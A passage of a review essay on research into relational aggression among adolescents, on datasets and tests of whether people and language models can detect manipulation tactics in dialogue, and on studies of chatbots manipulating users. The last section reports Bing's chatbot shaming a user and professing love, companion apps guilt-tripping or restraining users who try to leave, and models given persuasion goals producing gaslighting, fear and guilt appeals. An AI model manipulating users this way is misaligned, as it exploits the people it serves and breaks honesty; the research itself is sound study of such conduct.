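The lowest correlation, 0.16, comes from *Structure Matters* (Pattiselanno, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2015), a study of 2,674 Dutch adolescents. These researchers too asked one question about each kind of aggression, but they counted nominations only from the pupil's own clique, a friendship group averaging fewer than six members. In a clique of five, only four people can name a given pupil, so one friend with a grudge changes that pupil's score by a quarter of the scale.

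| Study | Who reported | Correlation between relational and open aggression | Who scored higher on relational aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Classmates, five questions for each kind | 0.65 and 0.73 | Boys |
| Malamut and colleagues, Dutch sample | Classmates, one question for each kind | 0.33 to 0.56 | Girls, in two grades out of three |
| McVay and colleagues | Classmates of the same sex, three questions for each kind | −0.12 to 0.31 between single questions | Girls |
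| Pattiselanno and colleagues | Members of the same clique, one question for each kind | 0.16 | – |
| Krahé and Busching | The adolescents themselves, five questions for each kind | – | Boys |

Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are, and there is a standard correction for this:

estimated true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

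If each of the clique study's questions had a reliability of only 0.4, the true correlation would be 0.16 ÷ 0.4, or 0.40. To reach the meta-analysis's 0.76, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.21, which is extremely low. Poor reliability probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

Leaving out pupils who didn't belong to a clique doesn't explain the low correlation either. Those pupils were more physically aggressive and less relationally aggressive than the others, so including them would probably have lowered it further. Friends may see each other differently than the rest of the class does. For example, a boy who fights with pupils from other groups might seem peaceful to his friends, who know that he gossips.

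The wording of the questions can also raise the correlation between relational and open aggression scores. To measure relational aggression, Malamut and colleagues asked Dutch pupils which of their classmates say mean things or gossip about others. But saying mean things to someone's face is open aggression, so a pupil who only insults people directly could still score high on the relational question.

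### What a high correlation means

Two kinds of aggression can correlate and still differ, as the table for the invented class shows. Ana mostly attacks people relationally, and Bo mostly attacks them openly. The correlation is 0.58 because Ana and Bo are above average on both kinds of aggression, while the other four children are below average on both. A teacher who knew only the correlation might treat Ana's and Bo's behavior as the same problem.

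If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.76 would mean that only about half of the children in the top tenth for direct aggression were also in the top tenth for indirect aggression. With a correlation of 0.16, it would be about 16%, compared with 10% by chance. These figures are approximate because real nomination scores are more lopsided than a bell curve, with most children getting hardly any nominations.

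This overlap makes it hard to isolate the effects of relational aggression. If relationally aggressive pupils are unpopular but most of them also hit people, the hitting might be the reason. Researchers therefore estimate the link between one kind of aggression and an outcome such as unpopularity while holding the other kind constant.

Wang and colleagues asked pupils which classmates they least liked to play or do activities with. Relational and overt aggression both correlated with these nominations, at between 0.55 and 0.66. From the correlations they report, we can calculate how strongly each kind of aggression is related to being disliked when the other is held constant. The standardized coefficient, which is on roughly the same scale as a correlation, is about 0.52 in one sex and 0.38 in the other for relational aggression, and 0.21 and 0.27 for overt aggression. Relational aggression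 therefore seems to have its own connection with being disliked, although the same classmates supplied all the nominations and may have named people they disliked for every bad quality on the list.

Card and his colleagues found that direct and indirect aggression were linked to different problems. According to a University of Arizona summary, direct aggression was related to delinquency, attention problems, poor peer relationships and a lack of helpful behaviour. Indirect aggression was related to depression and anxiety, but also to more helpful behaviour. The summary suggests that a child might need social skills to get others to join in indirect aggression.

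This explanation is plausible and fits Simon's picture of the charming manipulator. But it describes children who are more indirectly aggressive than others with the same level of direct aggression, and some samples may include few of them. The link with helpfulness also doesn't always appear. In the Chinese study, the correlations imply that it was practically zero in both sexes when overt aggression is held constant.

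It also isn't clear whether aggression leads to maladjustment or the other way round. Van Campen, in a research brief on the meta-analysis, writes that only longitudinal studies can show which comes first. A girl might complain about her friends because she is depressed and feels they have let her down, or she might become depressed because her gossip has cost her their friendship.

### Different ages, tempers and beliefs

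Krahé and Busching followed 1,854 adolescents in Berlin for three years, from an average age of 13 to 16. Each year, the adolescents reported how often they had pushed or hit someone, excluded someone, or spread gossip. On a scale from 0 to 4, average physical aggression fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while relational aggression rose from 0.63 to 0.68. The rise is tiny, and many older pupils had left school by the last survey, but the two kinds of aggression didn't decline together.

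Krahé and Busching also asked adolescents how acceptable they found various reactions to a nasty classmate. Those who approved of relational reactions, such as spreading rumours, reported more relational aggression a year later. Approval of kicking and pushing predicted later physical aggression, but only in two of the three years. Persuading pupils that hitting is wrong may therefore do little to reduce gossip unless schools address that too.

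McVay and colleagues studied emotions using experience sampling, in which pupils answered short questionnaires five times a day for four school days. The pupils reported how their last interaction with classmates had gone and how they felt, and completed about 90% of the questionnaires. This is a good way to record moods that people would soon forget. But the researchers measured aggression only once, beforehand, by peer nomination, so the study can't show whether a pupil started a rumour after a bad break time.

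They found that pupils whose classmates described them as cranky, impulsive or lacking in self-control were more aggressive, both physically and relationally. In the first version of the analysis, these descriptions accounted for 69% of the differences in physical aggression but only 17% of those in relational aggression. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording, because a boy who hits people will seem to lack self-control almost by definition. Boys who reacted more strongly to bad experiences with their peers were also more physically aggressive, but there was no comparable result for relational aggression in either sex.

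This modestly supports the idea that relational aggression is less emotional and more calculated than hitting. But the evidence on reactions is weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Even their basic finding that worse experiences went with worse feelings would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

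### Do girls do it more?

Card and his colleagues found that boys were clearly more directly aggressive than girls. Girls were more indirectly aggressive, but on average only slightly, with a correlation between sex and indirect aggression of about 0.03. This difference was a little larger when parents or teachers reported the aggression, and Van Campen asks whether such differences come from how adults see children. Adults who expect girls to gossip may notice it more when they do.

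The average sex difference is close to zero, but some groups show differences in opposite directions. In the eighth grade of the Dutch study, girls scored about half a standard deviation higher than boys on relational aggression. In the Chinese study, boys scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than girls. Both studies used nominations from classmates. Culture may be part of the reason, since Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which boys reported more indirect bullying than girls in China and less than girls in Britain.

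In Berlin, where adolescents reported on themselves, boys again scored higher than girls on relational aggression, although the gap was much smaller than for physical aggression. Boys may really have done more of both, or they may have been more willing to admit to them, since they also approved of both more than girls did.

Whether a study finds a sex difference can depend on which acts it asks about. In the Canadian study, girls received an average of 2.42 nominations for ignoring someone when angry, compared with 0.98 for boys. The difference for talking behind people's backs was smaller and not statistically significant. McVay and colleagues counted only nominations from the same sex, so they were also comparing girls' views of girls with boys' views of boys. If girls pay more attention to who isn't speaking to whom, they will name more people for ignoring others.

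### Relational aggression and popularity

Relationally aggressive adolescents are often popular. In the American high school, popularity correlated with indirect aggression at 0.62. This is compatible with the Chinese finding that classmates dislike them, because being popular is different from being liked. Pupils may agree that Ana is one of the most popular girls in the year and still not want to spend time with her.

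Malamut and colleagues used their three-year Dutch study to test whether popularity or relational aggression, such as gossip and exclusion, came first. Pupils who were more popular in the seventh grade became more relationally aggressive in the eighth, with a standardized coefficient of 0.41 for girls and 0.14 for boys. The same happened between the eighth and ninth grades. Relational aggression didn't predict later popularity, although the researchers had expected it to and some earlier studies had found that it did.

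They suggest that popular pupils use aggression to keep their status, and that unpopular pupils avoid it because others would retaliate. This is plausible, but popularity in the Dutch school was also very stable, so there was less change for anything to predict. Popularity scores in the seventh and eighth grades correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.49 for girls' relational aggression and 0.38 for boys'. Relational aggression might have helped some of these pupils become popular in primary school, before the study began.

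Visibility may also inflate the link between popularity and relational aggression. Everyone knows who the popular pupils are, so classmates may think of them whatever the question is. In the seventh grade, popular pupils received more nominations for gossip, but also for pushing and hitting, and for being willing to help. Popularity's correlation with relational aggression was about twice as large as its correlation with helping, though, so visibility can't easily explain the whole link.

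Pupils who said popularity was important to them were no more likely to become aggressive a year later. This is weak evidence against the idea that teenagers gossip deliberately to become more popular, but the researchers measured the desire for popularity with one question, and teenagers may not like to admit how much they care.

The link between status and aggression also seems to depend on who is in the clique. Pattiselanno and colleagues found that it was stronger in girls' cliques with more high-status than low-status members. They had predicted this, reasoning that people compete hardest when several others could take their place. A clique with one obvious leader may be more peaceful because nobody else expects to replace her.

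Popular pupils can be victims too. When Malamut and colleagues followed 370 American pupils for a year, both the most and the least popular became more likely than those in the middle to have mean things said about them. Popular pupils were not more likely to be left out. Spreading a rumour is a fairly safe way to attack someone with powerful friends, but others might take their side against anyone who tried to exclude them.

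### What the developmental studies have and what they left out

Developmental researchers usually recruit whole classes, so they have the comparison group that Simon lacked. In the Chinese study, about six in ten pupils said they had been a target of relational aggression at some time. Researchers also publish their questions, so the team in Guangzhou could translate American ones for Chinese pupils.

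The two traditions are closer on intent than they look. Several of the nomination items include a motive, such as talking badly about people "to hurt them", so a class of 11-year-olds has to judge whether the motive was there. Averaging many opinions reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a wrong idea about someone that the whole class shares.

The larger gap is that the standard scales for relational aggression cover the attack but not what the aggressor says when confronted about it. Suppose a teacher asks Ana why she spread a rumour, and she says that everyone was already talking about it, then asks why the teacher never speaks to Bo. Simon would call the first reply minimization and the second diversion. It is understandable that the scales omit such replies, since a classmate can report that Ana gossips but probably didn't hear her explain herself to the teacher.

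Research on moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse harmful conduct to themselves, comes closest. Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel (2014) combined 27 samples of children and adolescents and found that moral disengagement correlated with aggression at 0.28. The questionnaires include statements that make light of harm, such as that teasing doesn't hurt anyone. But like the How I Think questionnaire, they measure what people believe, not what they say when someone confronts them. To count how often people minimize or change the subject, researchers need a record of what both sides said.

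## Can people and language models recognise the tactics in dialogue?

People who read the same conversation agree fairly well on whether it contains manipulation, but less well on which tactic. Language models are less reliable. In tests on film dialogue, models from 2025 flagged nearly all the dialogues that people called manipulative, but also most of those that people had judged not manipulative. These findings come from dialogue collections that computer scientists built to train and test software. The categories in the best-known collection come from Simon.

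### From Simon's list to eleven labels

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Simon's list into a codebook and used it to label 4,000 film dialogues. The codebook has eleven techniques and five vulnerabilities that a manipulator might exploit, such as naivety and low self-esteem. The table shows roughly how each of Simon's eighteen tactics maps onto the codebook.

| Simon's tactic | MentalManip label | Main difference |
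|---|---|---|
| Denial, feigning confusion | Denial | One label for both |
| Selective inattention, diversion, evasion | Evasion | One label for ignoring something and for vague or irrelevant replies |
| Feigning innocence | Feigning innocence | Only covers suggesting that harm was accidental |
| Rationalization | Rationalization | – |
| Playing the victim | Playing the victim role | – |
| Playing the servant | Playing the servant role | – |
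| Shaming | Shaming or belittlement | Includes open criticism |
| Covert intimidation | Intimidation | – |
| Brandishing anger | Brandishing anger | – |
| Guilt-tripping, projecting the blame, vilifying the victim | Accusation | One label for all three |
| Seduction | Persuasion or seduction | Includes logical reasoning |
| Minimization | None | – |
| Lying | None | – |

The merged labels lose some useful distinctions. Al changed the subject when Don asked about his job, and Amanda wouldn't listen to her mother, but both would count as evasion. You can't use these labels to find out how often people divert a conversation.

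Guilt-tripping is even harder to find. The definition of "accusation" includes suggesting that someone is selfish, uncaring or has too easy a life, which is close to Simon's description of a guilt trip. But it also includes suggesting that someone is at fault, so "You left the gas on" could get the same label as "After all I've done for you". Minimizing, as when a man says he barely touched a woman, has no label, so an annotator would have to call it denial or rationalization, or choose no technique.

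Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's own benefit. The definition leaves out Simon's requirement that the aggressor hide what they are doing. A car salesman who gives a customer good reasons to buy would meet this definition, and his technique would fall under "persuasion or seduction". Buss and colleagues had the same problem when they counted giving reasons as a manipulation tactic.

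### Choosing and labelling the dialogues

Manipulation is uncommon in ordinary dialogue, so Wang and colleagues used two filters to find likely examples in 617 film scripts. One filter searched for 175 phrases taken from websites about what manipulative people say, such as "you are too sensitive", "you always do this" and "i do not remember". It found 1,406 dialogues.

For the other, they asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to pick out manipulative dialogues. They checked 1,378 of its choices by hand and agreed with only 464, about a third. They then used the checked examples to train a smaller model, which picked out 3,739 dialogues. After removing duplicates and poor-quality text, they had 4,876 dialogues for people to label.

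Because of this selection, the dialogues over-represent the kinds of manipulation that websites warn about, much as Simon's cases over-represent people whose partners had noticed something wrong. The filter had also flagged the dialogues that people later judged non-manipulative, so these are harder to recognise as such than ordinary conversation.

The annotators were 17 college students, 14 of them women. The researchers preferred applicants who had studied psychology or linguistics. Three students read each dialogue, with the characters' names replaced by "Person1" and "Person2", and said whether it contained manipulation. If they answered yes, they chose up to three techniques. They then said whether anyone was a victim, and if so chose up to two vulnerabilities.

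The dataset has two versions. One keeps the 2,915 dialogues on which all three students gave the same answer about manipulation, and the other uses the majority answer for all 4,000 that passed a quality review. In both, a technique counts only if at least two students chose it. About 70% of the dialogues in each version are manipulative, but because of the filters, this isn't an estimate of how often film characters manipulate each other.

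The students reported several difficulties. They recognised some of the films, including *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, and may have used what they knew about the plot. Sometimes both characters seemed to be manipulating each other. After long sessions, the students began to see manipulation too readily. The last point is only their impression, but it supports the worry that studying Simon's list could make Mary suspicious of honest remarks.

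### How far did the students agree?

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a dialogue the same label, averaged across dialogues. If three students all say yes, all three pairs agree, but if one says no, only one pair does. Chance agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset would match. It equals the sum of the squares of each label's share of the answers.

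Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.596, and their published counts reproduce it. All three students agreed on 2,915 dialogues, and one student dissented on the other 1,085:

- Observed agreement is (2,915 + 1,085 ÷ 3) ÷ 4,000 = 0.819.
- About 66.1% of the individual answers were yes and 33.9% were no, so chance agreement is 0.661² + 0.339² = 0.552.
- Kappa is (0.819 − 0.552) ÷ (1 − 0.552) = 0.596.

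Two students gave the same answer about 82% of the time, compared with the 55% expected by chance. Researchers usually call this level of agreement moderate. The calculation covers only the 4,000 dialogues that passed the quality review. If the 876 others included many disputed cases, agreement across all the dialogues the students read was lower.

Students who felt surer of their answers agreed slightly less with the others, but 17 people are too few to tell whether confidence and agreement are related.

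The kappa of 0.596 measures agreement only on whether a dialogue is manipulative. Wang and colleagues give no kappa for the techniques, but counts in their appendix give some indication of how often the students agreed on them. Of the 2,016 dialogues that all three students called manipulative, 1,748 (87%) got at least one technique label. When dialogues with a two-to-one majority are included, the figure is 2,154 out of 2,818 (76%). So in about a quarter of these dialogues, no two students chose the same technique.

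Even the 87% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because students would sometimes match by chance. If three students each picked one of the eleven techniques at random, at least two would share a technique in 26% of dialogues. If they each picked two, that figure would be 75%. We can't tell how much of their agreement was luck without knowing how many techniques they usually picked.

The students agreed much less often on vulnerabilities. Only 605 of the 2,016 unanimous dialogues (30%) got a vulnerability label, partly because students answered the vulnerability question only if they had seen a victim. Simon thinks manipulators exploit particular weaknesses, such as an overactive conscience, but a few lines of dialogue seldom show them.

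### How GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024

Researchers score a model against the human labels with two main measures. Precision is the share of the model's flags that match the labels, and recall is the share of the labelled cases that the model finds:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all labelled cases

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 583 dialogues, 399 of which the students had unanimously called manipulative. It flagged 345 as manipulative, 272 of them correctly, so its precision was 0.79 (272 of 345) and its recall was 0.68 (272 of 399). It classified about 66% of all the dialogues correctly, slightly fewer than the 68% or so that a program would get right by calling every dialogue manipulative.

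In a separate test on all 899 dialogues that the students had unanimously judged not manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 (35%) as manipulative, and Llama-2-13B, an older open model, flagged 879. Wang and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 Turbo tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation.

At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo would catch 34 of the 50 but also wrongly flag about 330 of the other 950, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. It would probably do better in everyday use, because most ordinary conversations are easier to recognise as non-manipulative than the film dialogues were. But a tool that warned people about their partners' messages would need a much lower false alarm rate.

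The researchers told the model that each dialogue contained manipulation, gave it definitions of the eleven techniques and asked which ones the manipulator used.

| Technique | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the victim role | 0.056 | 0.875 |
| Denial | 0.180 | 0.857 |
| Evasion | 0.208 | 0.714 |
| Accusation | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| Shaming or belittlement | 0.473 | 0.709 |
| Persuasion or seduction | 0.778 | 0.395 |

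When GPT-4 Turbo said that someone was playing the victim, it matched the students' label about one time in 18. Some of the mismatch is due to the test. The students could choose only three techniques, while the model had no limit, and the model's label counted as wrong if only one of the three students agreed with it. Precision also tends to be low for a rare label, because even occasional false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

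But the low scores for denial and evasion suggest that the model may also have labelled innocent replies as tactics because it already had information that one of the characters was manipulative. Tom might make the same mistake once he has decided that Leah is guilt-tripping him.

### Reality television, courtrooms and web videos

In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same eleven definitions to 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote each other out. They used a language model to search transcripts for three-person conversations that showed each technique, and for others that showed none. Five students then labelled each conversation.

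On average, 3.02 of the five students chose the final label for conversations without manipulation, the highest agreement for any category. Among the techniques, agreement was highest for brandishing anger (2.77), persuasion or seduction (2.60) and playing the servant (2.50), and lowest for denial (1.90), accusation (1.80) and feigning innocence (1.78). Each technique had only about ten conversations, so the order could easily change in a larger sample.

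Even so, the low scores for denial and feigning innocence make sense, because a reader usually can't tell whether a contestant did what someone accused them of. The score of 2.00 for evasion is more surprising, since a reader can spot an evasive answer by comparing it with the question. But the students also had to decide whether the evasion was manipulative, which is harder.

Khanna and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which tactics the students found easy to label. In one place they write that anger, shaming and persuasion were straightforward, and that accusation, denial and feigning innocence were challenging. In an appendix, they write that students generally found evasion and feigning innocence easier, had trouble with intimidation, and thought anger was especially hard to detect without hearing a voice. The agreement scores fit the first account better, though the students may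 have found some labels easy to apply without noticing that other students applied them differently.

The overall kappa, 0.429, is hard to interpret. If three of five students choose one label and the other two agree on another, only four of the ten pairs of students match. Observed agreement is then 0.4, and correcting for chance can only lower it. The average scores suggest that many conversations had less agreement than this. Students could give a conversation several labels, which the standard formula doesn't allow for, and this may explain why kappa is higher than the scores suggest.

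One example shows how broadly manipulation can be defined. Three contestants are talking about a puzzle that one of them has solved. Another tells him that he is "a great problem solver" and that they make a great team. The researchers count this as manipulation, and report that their method detected it when a more standard prompt didn't. The praise may well be strategic, as Al's flattery of Don was, but the speaker could also just be pleased about the puzzle.

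In the SELF-PERCEPT method, a model lists what each person says and does, including any inconsistencies, before deciding whether anyone is being manipulated. The reported scores with GPT-4o are a precision of 0.31, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.37. F1 combines precision and recall and can't be higher than their average, about 0.26 here. At least one of the scores must therefore be wrong or calculated differently, so the claimed improvement needs checking.

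Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIM*, turned to courtrooms. Their dataset, LegalCon, has 1,063 conversations from real hearings, including ones at the US Supreme Court, and from television shows such as *The People's Court*. They used a different list of eleven techniques:

- gaslighting
- guilt-tripping
- persuasion
- evasion
- framing the narrative
- dismissal
- character attack
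- deflection
- minimization
- emotional appeal
- playing the victim

This list would be more useful for studying the tactics that MentalManip merged or dropped, because it has separate labels for guilt-tripping, minimization, evasion and deflection. But its deflection label covers both shifting the focus and shifting the blame, which Simon lists separately. Playing the victim also requires that the person isn't really a victim, which is what the judge has to decide in many of these cases.

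The four researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with some help from language models, and later measured their agreement on 100 of them. They agreed most on whether there was manipulation, less on who the main manipulator was, and least on which techniques were used. Since they had designed the labels together, outsiders might well agree less.

*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a third dataset, ReaMent, taken from unscripted conversations in web videos. It has 5,000 dialogues, each labelled only as manipulative or not. To qualify, the twelve student annotators had to match at least 85% of the labels on 100 MentalManip dialogues. This test selects people who read manipulation the way the earlier students did, but the new annotators' kappa was still only 0.52.

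| Dataset | What annotators had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MentalManip (films) | Whether there is manipulation | 0.60 |
| ReaMent (web videos) | Whether there is manipulation | 0.52 |
| LegalCon (courtrooms) | Whether there is manipulation | 0.68 |
| LegalCon | Who the main manipulator is | 0.59 |
| LegalCon | Which techniques they used | 0.41 |
| MultiManip (*Survivor*) | Which techniques, or none | 0.43 |

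Khanna and colleagues named their dataset MultiManip. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different statistics and selected their dialogues differently. But the two figures that include the techniques are lower than all the others.

### Are newer models better?

Gao and colleagues also tested three models from 2025 without giving them any examples. The table shows how many of the manipulative dialogues each model caught and how many of the non-manipulative ones it wrongly flagged. The false-alarm rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, recall and test-set sizes.

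| Model | Films: caught / false alarms | Web videos: caught / false alarms | Courtrooms: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 96% / 80% | 94% / 85% | 46% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% / 64% | 71% / 57% | 40% / 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% / 82% | 94% / 84% | 40% / 4% |

On a similar sample of film dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo had caught 68% of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 40% of the others. The newer models miss far fewer, but mainly because they flag far more dialogues overall. They are modestly better at separating the two kinds of dialogue, as measured by d′, scoring between about 0.9 and 1.3 compared with 0.7 for GPT-4 Turbo. On the web videos, GPT-5 Chat classified about 71% of the dialogues correctly, while calling every dialogue manipulative would have been correct for about 70%.

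On courtroom conversations, the same models made the opposite mistake. They rarely flagged a conversation wrongly, but missed more than half of those the researchers had labelled manipulative. Perhaps the models treated selective storytelling and attacks on a witness's character as a normal part of arguing a case. If so, it isn't clear that the researchers were right and the models wrong.

Training on the labels helps. Gao and colleagues trained several small models on extra dialogues written by another language model and on explanations of the correct answers. The best results were 79% accuracy on film dialogues, 81% on web videos and 91% on courtroom dialogues. But the best model on films still wrongly flagged 84 of the 180 non-manipulative dialogues. The courtroom result could also be misleading. If most of the manipulative conversations came from television shows, a model could score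 well just by learning to tell a television court from the Supreme Court.

None of these tests of newer models covered Simon's techniques individually. On the courtroom list, a system that Sheshanarayana and colleagues built from a small model found the exact set of techniques in only 26% of conversations. Larger models might do better, but they would be scored against labels on which the researchers had agreed only moderately.

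A language model can mistake harmless talk for manipulation. Gao and colleagues describe an exchange in which two people are arranging a visit and one wonders why they are talking about somebody called Brad. Annotators had judged the whole exchange non-manipulative, but a small model trained with an older method labelled the arrangement guilt induction and the remark about Brad a distraction tactic.

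Hearing a conversation doesn't necessarily make manipulation easier to recognise. For *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) used software to turn written dialogues into speech. Models seldom flagged harmless speech but missed much more manipulation than they did in text, and people were also unsure. Simon says that a tone of voice can be enough to shame someone, and a synthetic voice can't supply the tone a real manipulator would have used, so real recordings might be easier to judge.

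### Finding out what the speaker meant

In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues had a language model infer what each person intended before it looked for manipulation. When Gao and colleagues tried this method with small models, one model's recall on the film dialogues fell from 62% to 28%, while another became slightly less accurate overall but less likely to flag everything.

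Larger models may follow such instructions better, but they still have to infer the speaker's intention from the same few lines of dialogue, with no new evidence. If a model infers from Leah's remark about her mother that Leah wants the car, it is still guessing her motive, just at an earlier step.

Human agreement has the same limit. If all 17 students called Leah's remark guilt-tripping, kappa would show that they understand the label in the same way and that her words fit it. They could still all be wrong about why she said it. High agreement is useful because researchers can't count a tactic that every annotator understands differently, but it can't replace evidence about what the speaker wanted.

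Some of these sources could supply such evidence. A film script often reveals later what a character intended, so researchers could compare labels based on one scene with the rest of the script. *Survivor* may be even more useful, because contestants often say in private interviews whom they are trying to fool and how. One group of annotators could label the conversations while another read only the interviews. Researchers could then check how often a remark labelled as a tactic was part of a plan the contestant had described.

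## Do chatbots use these tactics on users?

Some chatbots do use these tactics. Companion apps answer many goodbyes with guilt or pleading, and general-purpose chatbots produce guilt appeals, fear appeals and flattery when someone gives them a goal to pursue. How often this happens depends heavily on the instructions, so it makes sense to group the studies by what the researchers asked for. In instructed tests, researchers tell the model to manipulate. In provoked tests, they make manipulation likely by giving the model a hidden goal, or a user makes it likely by pushing the model. Spontaneous tactics appear in ordinary conversations, though the company behind the chatbot may still have given it instructions that users can't see.

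### Bing in February 2023

The best-known early examples come from a chatbot, code-named Sydney, that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. One user asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022. When he corrected it, it suggested that something was wrong with his phone, told him he had "not been a good user" and asked for an apology. From a person, these replies would count as denial and shaming on Simon's list, but the chatbot had probably just got the date wrong.

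The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to the same chatbot for about two hours. It told him that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose had provoked some of this by asking about its darker side, but it kept saying these things after he changed the subject. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

People shared these exchanges because they were so strange, so they can't show how often such things happened.

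### When a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and more often in longer ones.

The researchers then tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges of small talk, and then the researchers' program sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the abstract calls them real farewells. Two of the researchers sorted the replies and agreed almost perfectly, but they had devised the categories themselves.

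Five of the apps produced manipulative replies, 374 out of 1,000 in total. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none in 200. The table gives the number of each type of manipulative reply in the 1,000, calculated from the published percentages. Some replies fall into two categories.

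| Type of reply | Example or description | Replies in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user by the arm | 50 |
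| Ignoring the goodbye | The conversation carries on regardless | 12 |

The share of guilt appeals depends on which replies are counted. Replies like "I need you", which is both guilt-tripping and playing the victim, made up 8% of the total. "You're leaving already?" might make someone feel guilty, but friends also say it to be polite. Counting both types gives a share of up to 21%.

The researchers hadn't asked the chatbots to use these tactics, but it isn't clear where the tactics came from. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and whoever wrote a character may have made it clingy on purpose. De Freitas and colleagues think some companies exploit the moment of farewell to keep people on the app. The companies have a financial reason to do this, and a companion app can let people leave, as Flourish does. But we can't tell from the replies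 alone whether a tactic came from a company's decision, a character's script or habits the model picked up in training.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a scripted goodbye. The researchers chose the chatbot's reply, so the experiment tested how the tactics affect people. After a neutral reply, participants on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. After the plea "I exist solely for you", they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 more messages. After the promise of "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more.

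Guilt doesn't seem to be why participants wrote more. They rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt, and only anger and curiosity helped to explain the effect. Many were just being polite. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Guilt might have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

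In the last study, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated the imaginary company behind it. On a 100-point scale, the plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70, while it was 43 after the promise of "one more thing". So the tactic that kept people longest also annoyed them least, as Simon would expect of a well-hidden tactic.

A newer test, *CompanionSafe* (2026), also includes simulated users who want to leave. In one published dialogue, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gives the user the receipt they asked for and does not try to keep them talking.

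### Told to manipulate, or only to persuade

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots behave under different instructions. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write dialogues in which a chatbot was meant to steer a user towards some choice. One prompt asked for an airport assistant that guilt-trips a family with young children into paying for faster security checks. Other prompts asked the chatbot only to be persuasive, or only to be helpful. Seven people then judged the dialogues.

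Manipulation was found in 84% of the dialogues where the chatbot was told to manipulate, 75% where it was told to persuade and 10% where it was told to help. The tactics found most often in the persuasion dialogues were gaslighting (56%), fear (27%) and guilt-tripping (26%).

The jump from 10% to 75% matters because a company that wants its chatbot to sell things might well tell it to be persuasive without mentioning manipulation. But the figures for single tactics are shaky. Corrected for chance, agreement on guilt-tripping was only 0.23, compared with 0.61 for manipulation in general. "Gaslighting" meant making someone doubt their own judgment and rely more on the chatbot's advice, a definition that could cover a salesman asking whether you're sure the basic model will be enough.

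The same model also wrote both sides of each dialogue. In one published example, a meeting assistant hints that the user isn't quite succeeding as a leader, and the user soon agrees to buy the premium version, though a real manager might have ended the conversation.

Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). About two-thirds discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read arguments on cards. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they gave it a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone.

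A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the goal. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt.

| Study | Told to manipulate | Given a goal only | Told only to help |
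|---|---|---|---|
| Contro and colleagues | 84% of dialogues | 75% of dialogues | 10% of dialogues |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 30.3% of replies | 8.8% of replies | – |

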